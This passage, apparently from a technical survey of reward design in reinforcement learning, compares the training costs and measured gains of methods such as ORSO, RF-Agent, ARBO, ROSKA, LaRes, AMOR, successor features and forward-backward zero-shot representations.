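However, good rewards were common in this set, with 16 of the 96 scoring above 9. If a designer picked 15 of the rewards at random and trained on each in full, the best of them would rank about sixth on average, with a score near 9.7. That is about as good as D3RB's choices for the same budget. Generating a large set of rewards and dividing the budget among them should help mainly when good rewards are rare.

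### The need for a task score

ORSO needs a task score after every slice, because each candidate reward has its own scale and the returns their policies earn can't be compared. A success rate is easy to measure, but on a hard task every policy may still be at zero after its first slices, which gives the selection rule no basis for choosing among them.

Some qualities, such as a natural gait, may have no scoring formula. Asking people to judge the policy after every slice is impractical, because a budget of 15 runs contains 1,500 slices. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a vision-language model as the judge, or learning a score from human preferences. Such scores can be poor when video doesn't show what matters. In a small study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two people rated from video how well policies had completed their tasks. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78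 with the benchmark's score on Meta-World, but only 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. With a judge that unreliable, a selection rule would often give slices to the wrong candidates.

### Better proposals

A search also needs fewer runs if each new candidate is more likely to be good. Eureka shows the language model only the best reward from the previous round, so it discards most of the useful information from the other runs. Several newer methods make more use of past results.

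RF-Agent arranges all the rewards tried so far in a tree, where each reward is a revision of the one above it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, choose which reward to revise by starting at the top and repeatedly moving to the branch with the highest value of

(Q − Qmin) / (Qmax − Qmin) + λ(√(2 ln(Nparent + 1) / N) + v)

Q reflects the best task scores found in that branch, and N counts how often the search has visited it, so the square root favours branches the search has rarely visited. The term v comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. It helps early in a hard task, when all task scores are close to zero. The weight λ shrinks during the search, gradually shifting effort towards the best branches. The model then writes new rewards in five ways: changing the structure, changing the weights, combining the reward with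 other high scorers, reasoning about the sequence of revisions that led to it, or writing a deliberately different reward.

Gao and colleagues gave every method the same number of candidates, 80 per task in Isaac Gym and 512 in Bi-DexHands, a collection of two-handed manipulation tasks, and compared the scores, so their results don't show a saving in training runs. They write that RF-Agent "does not reduce the need for multiple RL training iterations". On a scale where training directly on the task score earns 0 and the human-written reward earns 1, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 in Isaac Gym with GPT-4o, compared with 2.00 for Eureka. Most of that lead comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The two reference scores for that task are 0.04 and 0.11, so the scale multiplies differences in the raw score by about 14.

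Other groups have not found a consistent advantage. On ten Bi-DexHands tasks with 128 candidates each, *Beyond Scripted Search* reports an average success rate of 0.71 for RF-Agent and 0.79 for Eureka. Liu and colleagues found that the two performed almost equally on the same tasks.

MLREF keeps the useful parts of earlier rewards. It stores terms such as "reach the handle" in a pool of named modules, and each reward is a weighted sum of modules from the pool. In every round, a language model adds, deletes or rewrites modules to make three versions of the pool, and each version supplies one reward for training. MLREF merges the versions that score close to the best result so far. If none does, it returns to the previous pool. A module's weight depends partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely the module's reward rose and fell with the task score during training.

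MLREF's measured gain is also in scores. Liu and colleagues ran three searches, each with nine rounds of three candidates, for a total of 81 runs, compared with 80 for Eureka and RF-Agent. MLREF's average score was higher than that of the better of those two methods, by 25.2% on seven Isaac Gym tasks and by 6.6% on the ten Bi-DexHands tasks. The Isaac Gym average uses the same scale as RF-Agent's, and about nine-tenths of the lead comes from the cabinet task, where MLREF succeeded almost every time and RF-Agent succeeded 70% of the time. On Bi-DexHands, MLREF scored best on only two of the ten tasks.

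*Beyond Scripted Search* (September 2026) reports a saving in runs. The paper first examines a tree search like RF-Agent's on seven Bi-DexHands tasks. Of 684 candidates, 77% neither improved on the best reward nor appeared in any later prompt, so they contributed nothing to the search. The paper's own method, ARBO, treats reward search as black-box optimisation, in which the only way to learn about a candidate is to test it. A language-model agent has access to the code, score, training curves and error messages of every past candidate. It chooses what to read, using ordinary file and search tools, keeps notes on what may have gone wrong, and writes the next batch. The agent can't run the evaluation or change the evaluation records. A fixed schedule determines when it refines the best reward and when it starts afresh.

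After 64 candidates, ARBO's average success rate on Bi-DexHands was higher than that of any of the five other methods after 128. Halving the number of runs saves roughly 64 hours of training per task, since a run took about an hour on average. But ARBO uses about 199,000 tokens per candidate, compared with 7,400 for Eureka, because its agent reads far more text than a fixed prompt contains. At $10 per million tokens, 64 candidates with ARBO cost about $127 and 128 with Eureka about $10. ARBO is therefore worthwhile if an hour of training costs more than about $1.80, or if the designer is in a hurry.

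The saving also depends on the task and the language model. In traffic light control, where the agent gets feedback on delays at every step, all methods ended at nearly the same level. ARBO's lead was largest in power grid control, where feedback is sparse and failures are harder to diagnose. With a language model that does not reason before answering, ARBO hardly improved on the reference rewards. All searches used a single training seed, so some of the differences on individual tasks may be due to luck.

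ARBO and RF-Agent still train every candidate for the full number of steps. A designer could combine either with a selection rule like ORSO's to stop weak candidates early, although the agent would then have only partial training curves to learn from.

### Many candidates at once or many rounds

A designer who gives every candidate a full run still has to decide how many to train in each round. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests this choice with Eureka on ten Meta-World tasks. Each search had 80 candidates, divided into anywhere from one round of 80 to 80 rounds of one.

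Among the first 16 candidates of each search, the arrangement into rounds made no clear difference on seven tasks. On the other three, opening a drawer, inserting a peg and moving an object to a target, a single round of 16 did worst. In a single round, the model receives no results, which matters more when the first attempts don't solve the task.

Another experiment varied the number of candidates from round to round. One schedule used 40, 20, 10, 5 and 5 candidates, on the theory that a search should explore widely first and refine later. A second schedule used the same numbers in reverse. On average, both had success rates within 0.02 of those from a constant eight candidates per round and from all 80 at once, and the two schedules were indistinguishable from each other.

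Most of these tasks are easy enough that 80 candidates nearly always include a good one, which would hide any benefit from varying the number of candidates per round. On the three hardest tasks, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the difference from a constant eight per round is −0.07 to +0.10 for the tapered schedule and −0.02 to +0.13 for the reverse schedule.

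Because these differences are so small, a designer with many machines can minimize waiting time by training most candidates at once. On a hard task, training them over a few rounds is worth the extra wait.

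## Reusing earlier policies and data

A search that trains every candidate from random weights, as Eureka does, doesn't reuse earlier policies or recorded steps in training. A designer can keep both. The recorded steps remain valid when the reward changes, but a policy trained on the old reward may be a good or a bad starting point for the new one.

### Relabelling stored transitions

A transition records the state, action, next state and reward from one environment step. When the reward function changes, only the reward in a stored transition needs updating, because the environment responds to an action in the same way whatever the designer rewards. In relabelling, the designer runs the new reward function on the stored states and actions and overwrites the old rewards.

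Suppose the old reward for the robot arm after each step is 5 × (1 − distance ÷ 10 cm), where distance is measured from the hand to the button. The new reward gives 0.5 points for each centimetre the hand moves closer to the button and 5 points for each centimetre the button goes down, and subtracts 0.1 points per step.

| What happened in the step | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| The hand moved from 7 cm to 6 cm from the button | 2.0 | 0.4 |
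| The hand rested on the button | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| The hand pushed the button down by 1 cm | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Under the old reward, resting on the button is worth as much as pressing it. Relabelling the recorded attempts with the new reward gives resting a small penalty and pressing the highest reward. An agent can learn this difference from those attempts, even though they were recorded before the new reward existed.

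If a revision to the reward also changes when an attempt ends, the designer has to recalculate the stored end markers as well as the rewards. Relabelling can't repair data after a change to the robot or the simulator's physics, because the same actions would lead to different next states.

### Why SAC can use old data and PPO can't

Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that a different policy chose. As *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes, they collect transitions in a replay buffer and sample them many times. A common example is soft actor-critic, or SAC. It trains a second network, the critic, whose output Q(s, a) predicts the return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. For each stored transition, SAC moves this prediction towards

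target = r + γ(Q(s′, a′) − τ ln π(a′ | s′))

Here a′ is a new action the current policy π chooses in the next state s′, and τ sets how strongly SAC encourages randomness in the policy. The reward function affects the target only through r. The target doesn't depend on which policy chose the stored action, so a relabelled buffer can train a critic for the new reward.

PPO is an on-policy algorithm. It evaluates an action by comparing the rewards that followed it with the rewards the current policy gets on average, so the episodes must come from that policy or a very similar one. Relabelling an older policy's episodes with the new reward function corrects the rewards, but they still reflect how the older policy behaved.

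Importance sampling can correct for this mismatch by weighting each action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. An action that the old policy chose half the time and the current one chooses 1% of the time gets a weight of 0.02, so the recording contributes almost nothing. If the probabilities are reversed, the weight is 50, and a few lucky or unlucky recordings dominate the estimate. PPO also limits how far this ratio can move in one update, which makes very old data even less useful.

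Importance sampling works better when the data are recent. In training language models to reason, *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) replaces uninformative groups of new answers with recent stored ones and uses importance sampling to correct for the difference. Its method performed about as well as the best existing one while generating substantially fewer answers. In reward design, the stored data come from policies trained on a different reward, which usually differ much more from the current policy.

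Relabelling therefore doesn't suit Eureka's original experiments or BIRD's Meta-World searches, which all use PPO. It could work for HumanoidBench, where BIRD uses the off-policy algorithm FastTD3.

Even with an off-policy algorithm, old data can't entirely replace new attempts. If no earlier policy pressed the button, relabelling won't create a transition in which the button goes down. The critic also has to estimate the value of actions missing from the buffer, and the policy will favour actions whose value the critic overestimates. The agent has to take new steps in the environment to reveal these errors.

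### One buffer for many rewards

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LaRes*, apply relabelling to a whole population of candidate rewards at once. Each reward has its own off-policy agent, but all the agents learn from one buffer. Their method, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also summarises it, works as follows:

1. A language model writes the rewards, and LaRes pairs each one with an agent.
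2. LaRes chooses which agent acts in the environment by Thompson sampling: it draws a random value from the plausible range of each agent's performance and picks the agent with the highest draw.
3. Each new transition goes into the shared buffer with one reward value from every candidate.
4. Every agent learns from the whole buffer, using the values from its own reward.
5. From time to time, the language model rewrites the less successful rewards, starting from the best one. LaRes relabels the buffer and restarts the affected agents from the best agent.

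If eight candidates each need a million environment steps, training them separately takes eight million. With a shared buffer, one million could be enough for all eight if the data collected by one agent are useful to the others, so sharing can reduce the number of steps by at most a factor of eight in this example. It doesn't reduce the computation for learning, because there are still eight agents to train. Sharing saves the most time when each step is slow, as in *REvolve*'s driving simulator or on a physical robot, and much less in Isaac Gym, where steps are fast.

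Li and colleagues report that LaRes outperformed strong baselines in both sample efficiency and final performance. They compared the whole method, including the restarts from the best agent, so the gain can't be attributed to the shared buffer alone.

Changing the reward during training can damage an agent. In the button example, a critic trained on the old reward predicts a return of about 500 for resting on the button indefinitely, since 5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) is 500. The correct value under the new reward is −10. Errors of that size cause large updates, which can ruin a working policy. LaRes guards against this by rescaling rewards and constraining changes to the agents' parameters.

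*ARS* (2025), a method for learning several tasks at once, adjusts the scale of each task's rewards based on past values and periodically resets the networks to reduce overfitting. Reward designers could use a similar reset, keeping the relabelled buffer but training fresh networks for each new candidate reward.

Sharing data also makes it harder to judge how learnable a reward is. An agent whose only reward is the success flag might never see a success on its own, but it might do well with a shared buffer because other agents, guided by better rewards, have already pressed the button many times.

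### Blending an old policy with random weights

A designer who uses PPO can't make much use of an old buffer but can start from an old policy. The simplest warm start copies all its weights. ROSKA copies only part of each. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, set the starting weights for a new run to

α × (weights of the best earlier policy) + (1 − α) × (random weights)

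ROSKA starts a new policy from a blend of the earlier policy's weights and random ones, with α setting the earlier policy's share. With α = 1 the new policy is an exact copy, and with α = 0 it starts from scratch. The random part is meant to keep the network able to learn. An α of 0.6 doesn't produce a policy 60% as good as the original, so ROSKA has to find a suitable value by trial.

ROSKA searches for the best α separately for each candidate, using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a curve with error bars to the scores measured so far and then tries the α with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far. The search starts with six values from 0 to 1 and makes 12 trials in all. Each trial lasts 200 epochs, compared with 3,000 for a full run in the same experiments. ROSKA then trains the best blend for each candidate for 300 more epochs, and the best of the six candidates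 for another 2,500. It keeps the result only if it beats the previous best policy.

Over five rounds of six candidates, the epochs add up as follows:

| Part of the search | Epochs |
|---|---|
| First round, with no policy to inherit | 5,500 |
| Probes to choose α | 57,600 |
| 300 more epochs for each candidate | 7,200 |
| 2,500 more for each round's winner | 10,000 |
| ROSKA total | 80,300 |
| Eureka, 30 candidates at 3,000 each | 90,000 |

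The total saving is only 11%, because the probes use 72% of ROSKA's epochs. A designer who knew a good α could skip the search and still give each candidate 500 epochs before choosing the best one. That schedule would take 27,500 epochs, less than a third of Eureka's total.

Huang and colleagues tested ROSKA on six Isaac Gym tasks. It scored higher than Eureka on all of them, with an average improvement of 95.3% on a scale normalised by the human-written rewards. They also compared fixed values of α on Ant and Humanoid, where a simulated body must run fast, and on ShadowHand, where a robot hand must turn an object.

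| Starting policy | Ant | Humanoid | ShadowHand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10.25 | 7.24 | 9.56 |
| Half copied | 11.00 | 8.13 | 15.90 |
| Fully copied | 11.06 | 6.24 | 21.58 |
| Blend chosen by search | 12.07 | 9.10 | 24.34 |

Copying the whole policy produced most of the gain on ShadowHand but did worse than starting from scratch on Humanoid. The Humanoid scores also varied far more (standard deviation 3.76 against 0.64), so some of those runs probably went badly wrong.

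A smaller version of ROSKA, with fewer probes and less training for each winner, used 56% of Eureka's epochs. It roughly matched Eureka on Ant and Humanoid and scored 13.7 on ShadowHand. For a designer satisfied with Eureka's results, the saving is therefore closer to half.

### How much of the gain is extra training?

ROSKA's best policies have also trained for longer than Eureka's. Each round adds up to 3,000 epochs to the policy it inherits, so a fifth-round policy can have trained for up to 15,000 epochs, compared with 3,000 for a Eureka policy. In the two versions of ROSKA that use less compute, the maximums are 7,000 and 9,000 epochs.

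| Version | Most epochs behind one policy | ShadowHand score |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 3,000 | 9.5 |
| ROSKA with 56% of Eureka's total | 7,000 | 13.7 |
| ROSKA with 74% | 9,000 | 14.4 |
| ROSKA with 89% | 15,000 | 24.3 |

The score rises with the most training any single policy could have received. No comparison includes a policy trained for 15,000 epochs on a single Eureka reward, so some of ROSKA's lead may come from longer training rather than better rewards. Longer training can't explain all of the lead, because full copying did so badly on Humanoid.

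ROSKA is designed to improve an existing policy using rewards suited to that policy, and it produced better policies in fewer total epochs. That is enough for a designer who only wants a working robot hand, but one who will need to retrain later, after correcting the simulator or changing the algorithm, needs a reward that works without the inherited policy.

### The warm start in RDA

The Reward Design Agent (RDA), one of the methods in the BIRD comparison, can start training from a copy of the previous best policy, without blending. This warm start is an optional way to reduce the cost of training. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) designed RDA for instructions that specify how a robot should do a task as well as what it should achieve. A vision-language model splits the instruction into subtasks, watches videos of each trained policy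 and scores how well the policy completed each subtask. It then revises both the subtasks and the reward.

Lee and colleagues added the parts to Eureka one at a time to find out which ones helped. They used two hard tasks, plugging in a charger and having a humanoid push a package. They measured success and alignment, which is a model's rating of how well the behaviour followed the instruction.

| Method | Success | Alignment |
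|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| With warm start | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| With warm start and video analysis | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Full RDA, with subtasks | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The gains of 0.05 and 0.04 could easily be due to chance, since each task was run with three seeds. Video analysis made a far larger difference. Across all four HumanoidBench tasks in the main experiments, RDA followed instructions better than Eureka (alignment of 0.70 against 0.47) but succeeded slightly less often (0.42 against 0.52).

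### Old habits and lost capacity to learn

An inherited policy may keep doing what the old reward encouraged. In RDA's package task, for example, the humanoid first learned to move the box by leaning its torso against it, although the instruction called for a controlled push. RDA changed the reward so that moving the box forward counted only while both hands touched it. A policy copied from the leaning one starts with behaviour that no longer earns this part of the reward, and has to find the two-handed push by varying a movement incompatible with it.

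The habit didn't prevent improvement in this case. RDA's alignment on the task rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over later rounds. But a new agent without the habit might have found the push sooner.

Long training can also make a network slow to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. Huang and colleagues warn that a fully converged policy may need more epochs to adapt to a new reward than a policy trained from scratch. If the new reward is very different, training may not converge. Their humanoid rewards changed gradually. Forward speed kept a weight of 2.0 for four rounds while the language model added and adjusted smaller terms for posture and rotation. Warm starts should work best for small revisions like these.

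Old habits and lost plasticity produce similar learning curves, and random blending may help with both. To tell them apart, a designer can train a new network to imitate the old policy and then train it on the new reward. The new network has the same habits but hasn't been through the long training. If it learns much faster than the original network, lost plasticity was probably the main problem.

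### Credit for earlier work

A warm start can also make a poor reward look good. Suppose training for every candidate reward in the second round of the button-press search starts from the policy that succeeds in 89% of attempts. A reward that is zero at every step gives the agent almost nothing to learn from, so the policy may stay near 89%. A policy trained from scratch on a sensible new reward might reach only 80%, so comparing the two scores would favour the useless reward.

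Giving all the candidates in a round the same starting policy makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the scores measure how well each reward improves that policy. A reward for pressing harder might improve it a lot but fail to train an arm from scratch to reach the button. Scores from different rounds are harder to compare, because later candidates start from better policies. ROSKA also keeps only policies that beat the previous best, so its best score can't fall from one round to the next, even if the new rewards are poor.

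### BIRD's test of warm starts

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices, including warm starts, where each run starts from the best policy found so far. Warm starts were not among the four choices that clearly helped. The experiment covered six Meta-World and three MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each, using whichever of Eureka, RDA and CARD the choice applied to. The paper measured the effect as the change in task score divided by the standard deviation of the baseline scores, so that results from easy and hard tasks could be averaged.

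Some features of the experiment may have hidden a benefit of the warm start. Published methods were already close to the maximum score on three of the Meta-World tasks. BIRD copied the policy without ROSKA's random blending, and turning the warm start on changed more than one setting at once. However, BIRD's deliberately modest PPO setup should leave many policies on the harder tasks with room to improve after a million steps. A warm start could give those policies several million steps of accumulated training, but it produced no clear gain on average.

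The experiment compared scores after equal amounts of new training, so it didn't test whether a warm-started run could reach the same score in fewer steps, which is more important to a designer trying to save money. ROSKA's smaller version suggests that large savings are possible on some tasks, but BIRD and RDA give little reason to expect better scores from copying a policy alone.

ERA-S and ERA-U, BIRD's two highest-ranked methods, both use warm starts, but their success doesn't show whether warm starts help. They have the feature because they were built on RDA, and none of the 24 configurations tried during their development removed it. By the fifth round, their policies may also have had up to five times as much training as those of methods that start from scratch.

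### Signs that reuse is distorting the comparison

The easiest way to check how much a new reward contributes is to measure the inherited policy's task score before any new training. If it starts at 89% and ends at 91%, the new reward accounts for at most two percentage points of the final score. As a control, the designer should also continue training the inherited policy on the old reward for the same number of steps. If the control also reaches 91%, the new reward has produced no measurable improvement.

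A narrow spread of scores is another warning sign. Eureka's first eight reward functions for the button task produced policies with success rates from 0% to 89%. If eight equally varied candidates all score between 87% and 91% after a warm start, the starting policy probably explains most of the result. Including a useless reward, such as zero at every step, shows how high a candidate can score without teaching the agent anything.

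The values of α chosen in ROSKA can also indicate whether the old policy is helping. If values near 1 do best in short probes even for very different rewards, the probes may be measuring old skills that haven't yet had time to fade. Longer probes for two or three candidates would show whether those values still do best. Values near 0 suggest that the old policy isn't helping, so the designer can skip the probes and start from scratch.

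When reusing a relabelled buffer, the designer can compare the critic's predicted returns with the returns the agent earns in new attempts. Predictions that stay far too high suggest that the buffer lacks the transitions needed to correct them. Recording which agent produced each success also helps, because if a candidate reward's agent learned only from other agents' successes, its score is weak evidence of whether the reward can guide a new agent to the goal.

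When these checks raise doubts, the designer can train new agents from random weights on two candidate rewards, one ranked high and one ranked low, with separate buffers and equal budgets. If the order reverses, the shared starting point has probably distorted the ranking, though running a second seed for each reward would help rule out chance. Even if the order holds, both agents may perform too poorly to use.

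## Training once for many possible rewards

Relabelled data and warm starts reduce the work in each training run, but every new candidate reward still needs its own run. A designer who expects many revisions can instead do one large training run at the start and get behaviour for each later reward almost immediately. That run can produce a policy that takes the reward weights as an input, or a general representation of the environment from which the designer can calculate a policy for a new reward. With a fast simulator, the designer can also skip policy training while searching for a reward and use a planner to choose the actions.

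Preparing for many rewards pays off once the number of revisions exceeds

upfront cost ÷ (cost of retraining once − cost of trying one revision)

If the preparation takes 20 hours, retraining takes 2 hours and trying a revision takes 0.1 hours, each revision saves 1.9 hours and the preparation saves time overall from the 11th revision (20 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 10.5). If the designer still trains fully on one candidate in four as a check, the average time per revision rises to 0.6 hours and the overall saving starts at the 15th. BIRD's standard search tries 40 candidates, and the people who tuned Lunar Lander by hand changed their weights 44 to 50 times, so real searches can easily be long enough for the preparation to save time.

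### One policy for every set of weights

Most candidate rewards are weighted sums, and many revisions change only the weights. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy to cover all possible weights. Their simulated humanoid and two-legged robot imitate recorded human movements. The reward has seven terms, for the upper body, the lower body, the feet, the position of hands and feet, the orientation of the trunk, speed and smoothness. These terms often conflict. For example, a robot that follows a fast dance very closely tends to jitter, which lowers its smoothness reward.

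Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, AMOR draws seven random weights that add up to 1. They stay fixed until the episode ends.
2. The policy receives these weights as an input, together with the state and the movement to imitate.
3. After each step, the environment returns seven separate rewards. The critic also predicts seven separate returns.
4. AMOR calculates how much better or worse than expected each action was on every term, multiplies the seven results by the weights and adds them up. An extended version of PPO uses this total to update the policy.

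The method relies on the fact that the return of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the returns:

return = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w₇G₇

where G₁ to G₇ are the returns for the separate terms. Training took about five days for each character on one RTX 4090, with 8,192 simulated copies running at once and about nine hours of recorded movement to imitate. After that, a change in the weights affects the behaviour immediately.

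Alegre and colleagues used this to tune the physical robot while it moved. With equal weights, its joints jittered much more during a dance than they did in simulation, and a higher weight on smoothness reduced the jitter. A double pirouette needed a high weight on speed at the start to build up enough rotation, and a higher weight on smoothness at the end to come out of the spin. Finding these settings took about a day, compared with five days for training, and Alegre and colleagues conclude that "tuning with retraining would be infeasible".

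That comparison is a little too favourable, because five days is how long AMOR's own policy took to train. An ordinary PPO policy with fixed weights learned faster and earned a higher total reward in the researchers' test, though they expect the gap to shrink with longer training. If a fixed-weight run also took five days, AMOR would save time from the second set of weights onward. If it took one day, AMOR would save time from the sixth. A day of tuning on a robot probably involves more than six settings, so the conclusion holds for this task. It wouldn't hold for plain humanoid walking, where Seo and colleagues trained a policy in 15 minutes. Five days is enough for 480 such runs, although a weight-conditioned policy for walking alone would also train much faster than AMOR did.

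The policy is also likely to be less reliable at extreme weights. AMOR draws all weight combinations with equal probability, so a given term gets more than half the total weight in only 1 in 64 episodes. A designer who expects to need a very high weight on smoothness can draw such weights more often during training.

A larger limitation is that the policy covers only the seven reward terms it was trained on. If the designer adds a penalty for noisy motors or rewrites the speed term, the five-day training has to be repeated. Alegre and colleagues partly avoided this by training a small second policy that chooses the seven weights at every moment to maximise a new reward, in this case a score for how real the movement looked. The original policy stayed unchanged, and the second trained much faster. On the humanoid, the average error in joint angles was 9.55 degrees, compared with 10.02 with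 equal weights. This method works only if some mixture of the old terms produces behaviour that scores well on the new reward.

### Testing whether the weights work

A policy that receives weights as an input may still ignore them. Alegre and colleagues directly tested one of their seven terms, smoothness, and its reward rose as they increased its weight. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues ran a broader test on three games with the same kind of algorithm (*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, 2026). For each game they trained 30 agents, kept the best one and ran it with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights. They measured the Spearman correlation between the weight on each term and the return the agent earned from that term. A value of 1 means a higher weight always brought a higher return.

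| Game | Correlation between weight and return |
|---|---|
| Tetris | combos 0.87, dropping pieces 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |
| Snake | death 0.96, food −0.16, corpses −0.66 |
| MOBA, a team battle game | experience 0.74, death 0.52, towers 0.06 |

The weights worked well in Tetris. In Snake, the agent earned a lower return from the corpse term when that term had a higher weight, and the weight on food had little effect. A designer who relied on this agent to compare rewards could wrongly conclude that the corpse term was harmful. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that the results in Snake may be due to the reward terms, the training or the structure of the game.

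Standard measures for these policies did not reveal the problem. The most common one, hypervolume, measures how much of the range of possible outcomes a set of results covers or exceeds. In the battle game, an ordinary PPO agent that never sees the weights scored 1.33, while the weight-conditioned agent scored 0.37. Another measure, expected utility, uses the agent's best result for each set of weights, even if the agent produced that result under different weights. PPO also tended to reach better results overall, so flexibility again meant somewhat lower performance.

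The correlations also have a weakness. All the weights changed from one test to the next, so even a perfect policy could score below 1, since the return from food may depend on the weight on staying alive. A cleaner test is to raise one weight and keep the others in the same proportion. Under a perfect policy, the return from that term can't fall. If the old behaviour earned more from the term than the new one, raising the weight would have helped the old behaviour more, so a perfect policy would not have switched. A designer can run this test for each term in simulation, and any clear fall means the policy is not responding properly to that weight.

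### Scoring stored policies under new weights

A designer who already has several trained policies can reuse them without training a weight-conditioned one. The method describes each step by a few numbers called features, such as distance covered or energy used, and records how much of each feature a policy collects. The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted totals after taking action a in state s and then following the policy:

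ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]

Here φ(s₁) is the list of features in the next state, φ(s₂) is the list in the state after that, and so on. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of the action is the sum of these totals with the same weights.

Suppose a designer has stored two walking policies and recorded how far each one walks and how high it lifts its feet. The first version of the reward gives distance a weight of 1 and foot height a weight of −0.5, because high steps waste energy. The robot then has to cross rough ground, so the designer changes the weights to 0.2 and 1.

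| Policy | Feature totals | Return with weights (1, −0.5) | Return with weights (0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast walk | (10, 2) | 10 − 1 = 9 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| High-stepping walk | (6, 8) | 6 − 4 = 2 | 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 |

The fast walk has the higher return under the old weights, and the high-stepping walk does under the new ones. Comparing them takes two multiplications and one addition per policy. If the designer dislikes the policy with the highest return, the new reward probably has a fault, and the designer has learned this without any training.

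Reusing stored policies saves training from the first revision if earlier rounds of the search already produced them, because their feature totals can come from recorded attempts. If the designer has to train ten policies specially, that takes ten training runs, so the net saving starts at the 11th revision.

### Why the best stored policy can miss the optimum

The best possible policy may not be among the stored ones. Suppose the robot could also learn a third walk with feature totals of (9, 7). With both weights set to 1, this walk would have a return of 16, compared with 12 for the fast walk and 14 for the high-stepping one. A designer who only compares stored policies will choose the high-stepping walk without finding out that a better one exists.

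Switching between stored policies during an attempt can help. In generalized policy improvement, the agent calculates the value of each action available in the current state under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value. The resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy. However, each value assumes that the agent takes one action and then follows a single stored policy to the end, so the agent can miss plans that require a longer combination of policies.

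For example, suppose one stored policy fetches a key and then stands still, while another walks to a locked door and opens it only if it already has the key. The new reward is given only for opening the door. When the agent is several steps from the key, taking any one action and then following either policy won't open the door, so every action has a value of zero and the agent has no reason to move toward the key. Picking up the key has a positive value only when the agent is one step away from it, because the door policy could then finish the task.

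Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on the loss from this method:

loss ≤ C₁ × (distance from the new weights to the nearest stored ones) + C₂ × (error in writing the reward as a weighted sum) + C₃ × (error in the learned totals)

The "stored ones" are the weights for which the stored policies are optimal. The first term shrinks as the designer stores more policies, but with many features, it takes many policies to cover the possible weights densely. Universal successor features remove this term by training one network for all weights, much as AMOR does. That network has more to learn, so the error in its totals may grow.

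### Forward-backward representations

Successor features cover only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features, so the choice of features can decide whether the method works at all. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) gives the example of an agent that moves around a ring of positions. One feature per position would allow a reward for reaching any of them, but the sine and cosine of the agent's angle are enough. In a maze, the agent's two coordinates are a poor choice, because a weighted sum of them can only reward going as far as possible in one direction and can't describe a goal in the middle.

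Forward-backward representations avoid this choice by learning the features from recorded transitions without rewards. They consist of two networks, a forward network F and a backward network B, and a family of policies. Each policy has a task vector z, a list of perhaps 50 numbers. The product

F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

estimates how often the agent will visit state s′ after taking action a in state s and then following the policy for z, relative to how common s′ is in the data. Multiplying this by the reward in each state and averaging over the data gives the value of the action:

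value = E[F(s, a, z) · B(s′) r(s′)] = F(s, a, z) · E[r(s′)B(s′)]

F doesn't depend on s′, so it can move outside the average. What remains inside is the only part that depends on the reward, and it becomes the task vector:

z = E[r(s)B(s)]

The policy for a task vector z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. During pre-training, the algorithm draws many random task vectors and learns a policy for each, so a suitable policy should already exist when the designer writes a reward. If actions are continuous, a separate network learns to choose them.

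For example, suppose the data contain three states with B values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the reward gives them 2, 0 and 1. The task vector z is the average of reward times B, which is (1, 1/3). If the designer raises the reward for the second state to 3, z becomes (1, 4/3), and the agent immediately switches to the policy for that vector. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 states to calculate z for most tasks, which takes no longer than screening a candidate on recorded trajectories.

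In theory, this gives the best policy for any reward if F and B are exact. With a finite task vector in a continuous environment, the method is exact only for rewards that are weighted sums of the numbers in B.

The method also assumes that the objective is a sum of rewards over the states the agent visits. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends it to objectives that depend on the overall pattern of visits, such as matching the states in a demonstration or exploring as widely as possible. The extended method learns policies with varying amounts of randomness and searches among them once the objective is known. Designers who write ordinary reward functions don't need this extension.

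### How close zero-shot policies come to trained ones

Touati and colleagues compared zero-shot policies with TD3, an off-policy algorithm trained separately on each reward using the same recorded data. Their 13 tasks involved a maze and three simulated bodies, and they used three datasets and ten seeds. Forward-backward representations reached 81% of TD3's score on average and 85% on the best dataset. The next-best method, a form of successor features, reached 74%.

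These percentages don't measure how much worse the policies are than policies trained in the simulator. TD3 was also limited to the recorded data, and on one dataset it did poorly on every task with the four-legged body. The gap is likely to be larger for a designer who would otherwise retrain in a simulator.

Methods have improved since then. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) tested nine methods on 65 tasks, and its own method outscored TD-JEPA, a 2025 method that predicts future features. On 20 tasks with simulated bodies, the average return rose from 661 to 714 out of a maximum of 1,000. On 45 navigation, manipulation and puzzle tasks, the average success rate rose from 38.0% to 48.4%. These are absolute scores, not percentages of what separate training would achieve, but with a success rate below 50%, the behaviour could still often mislead a designer.

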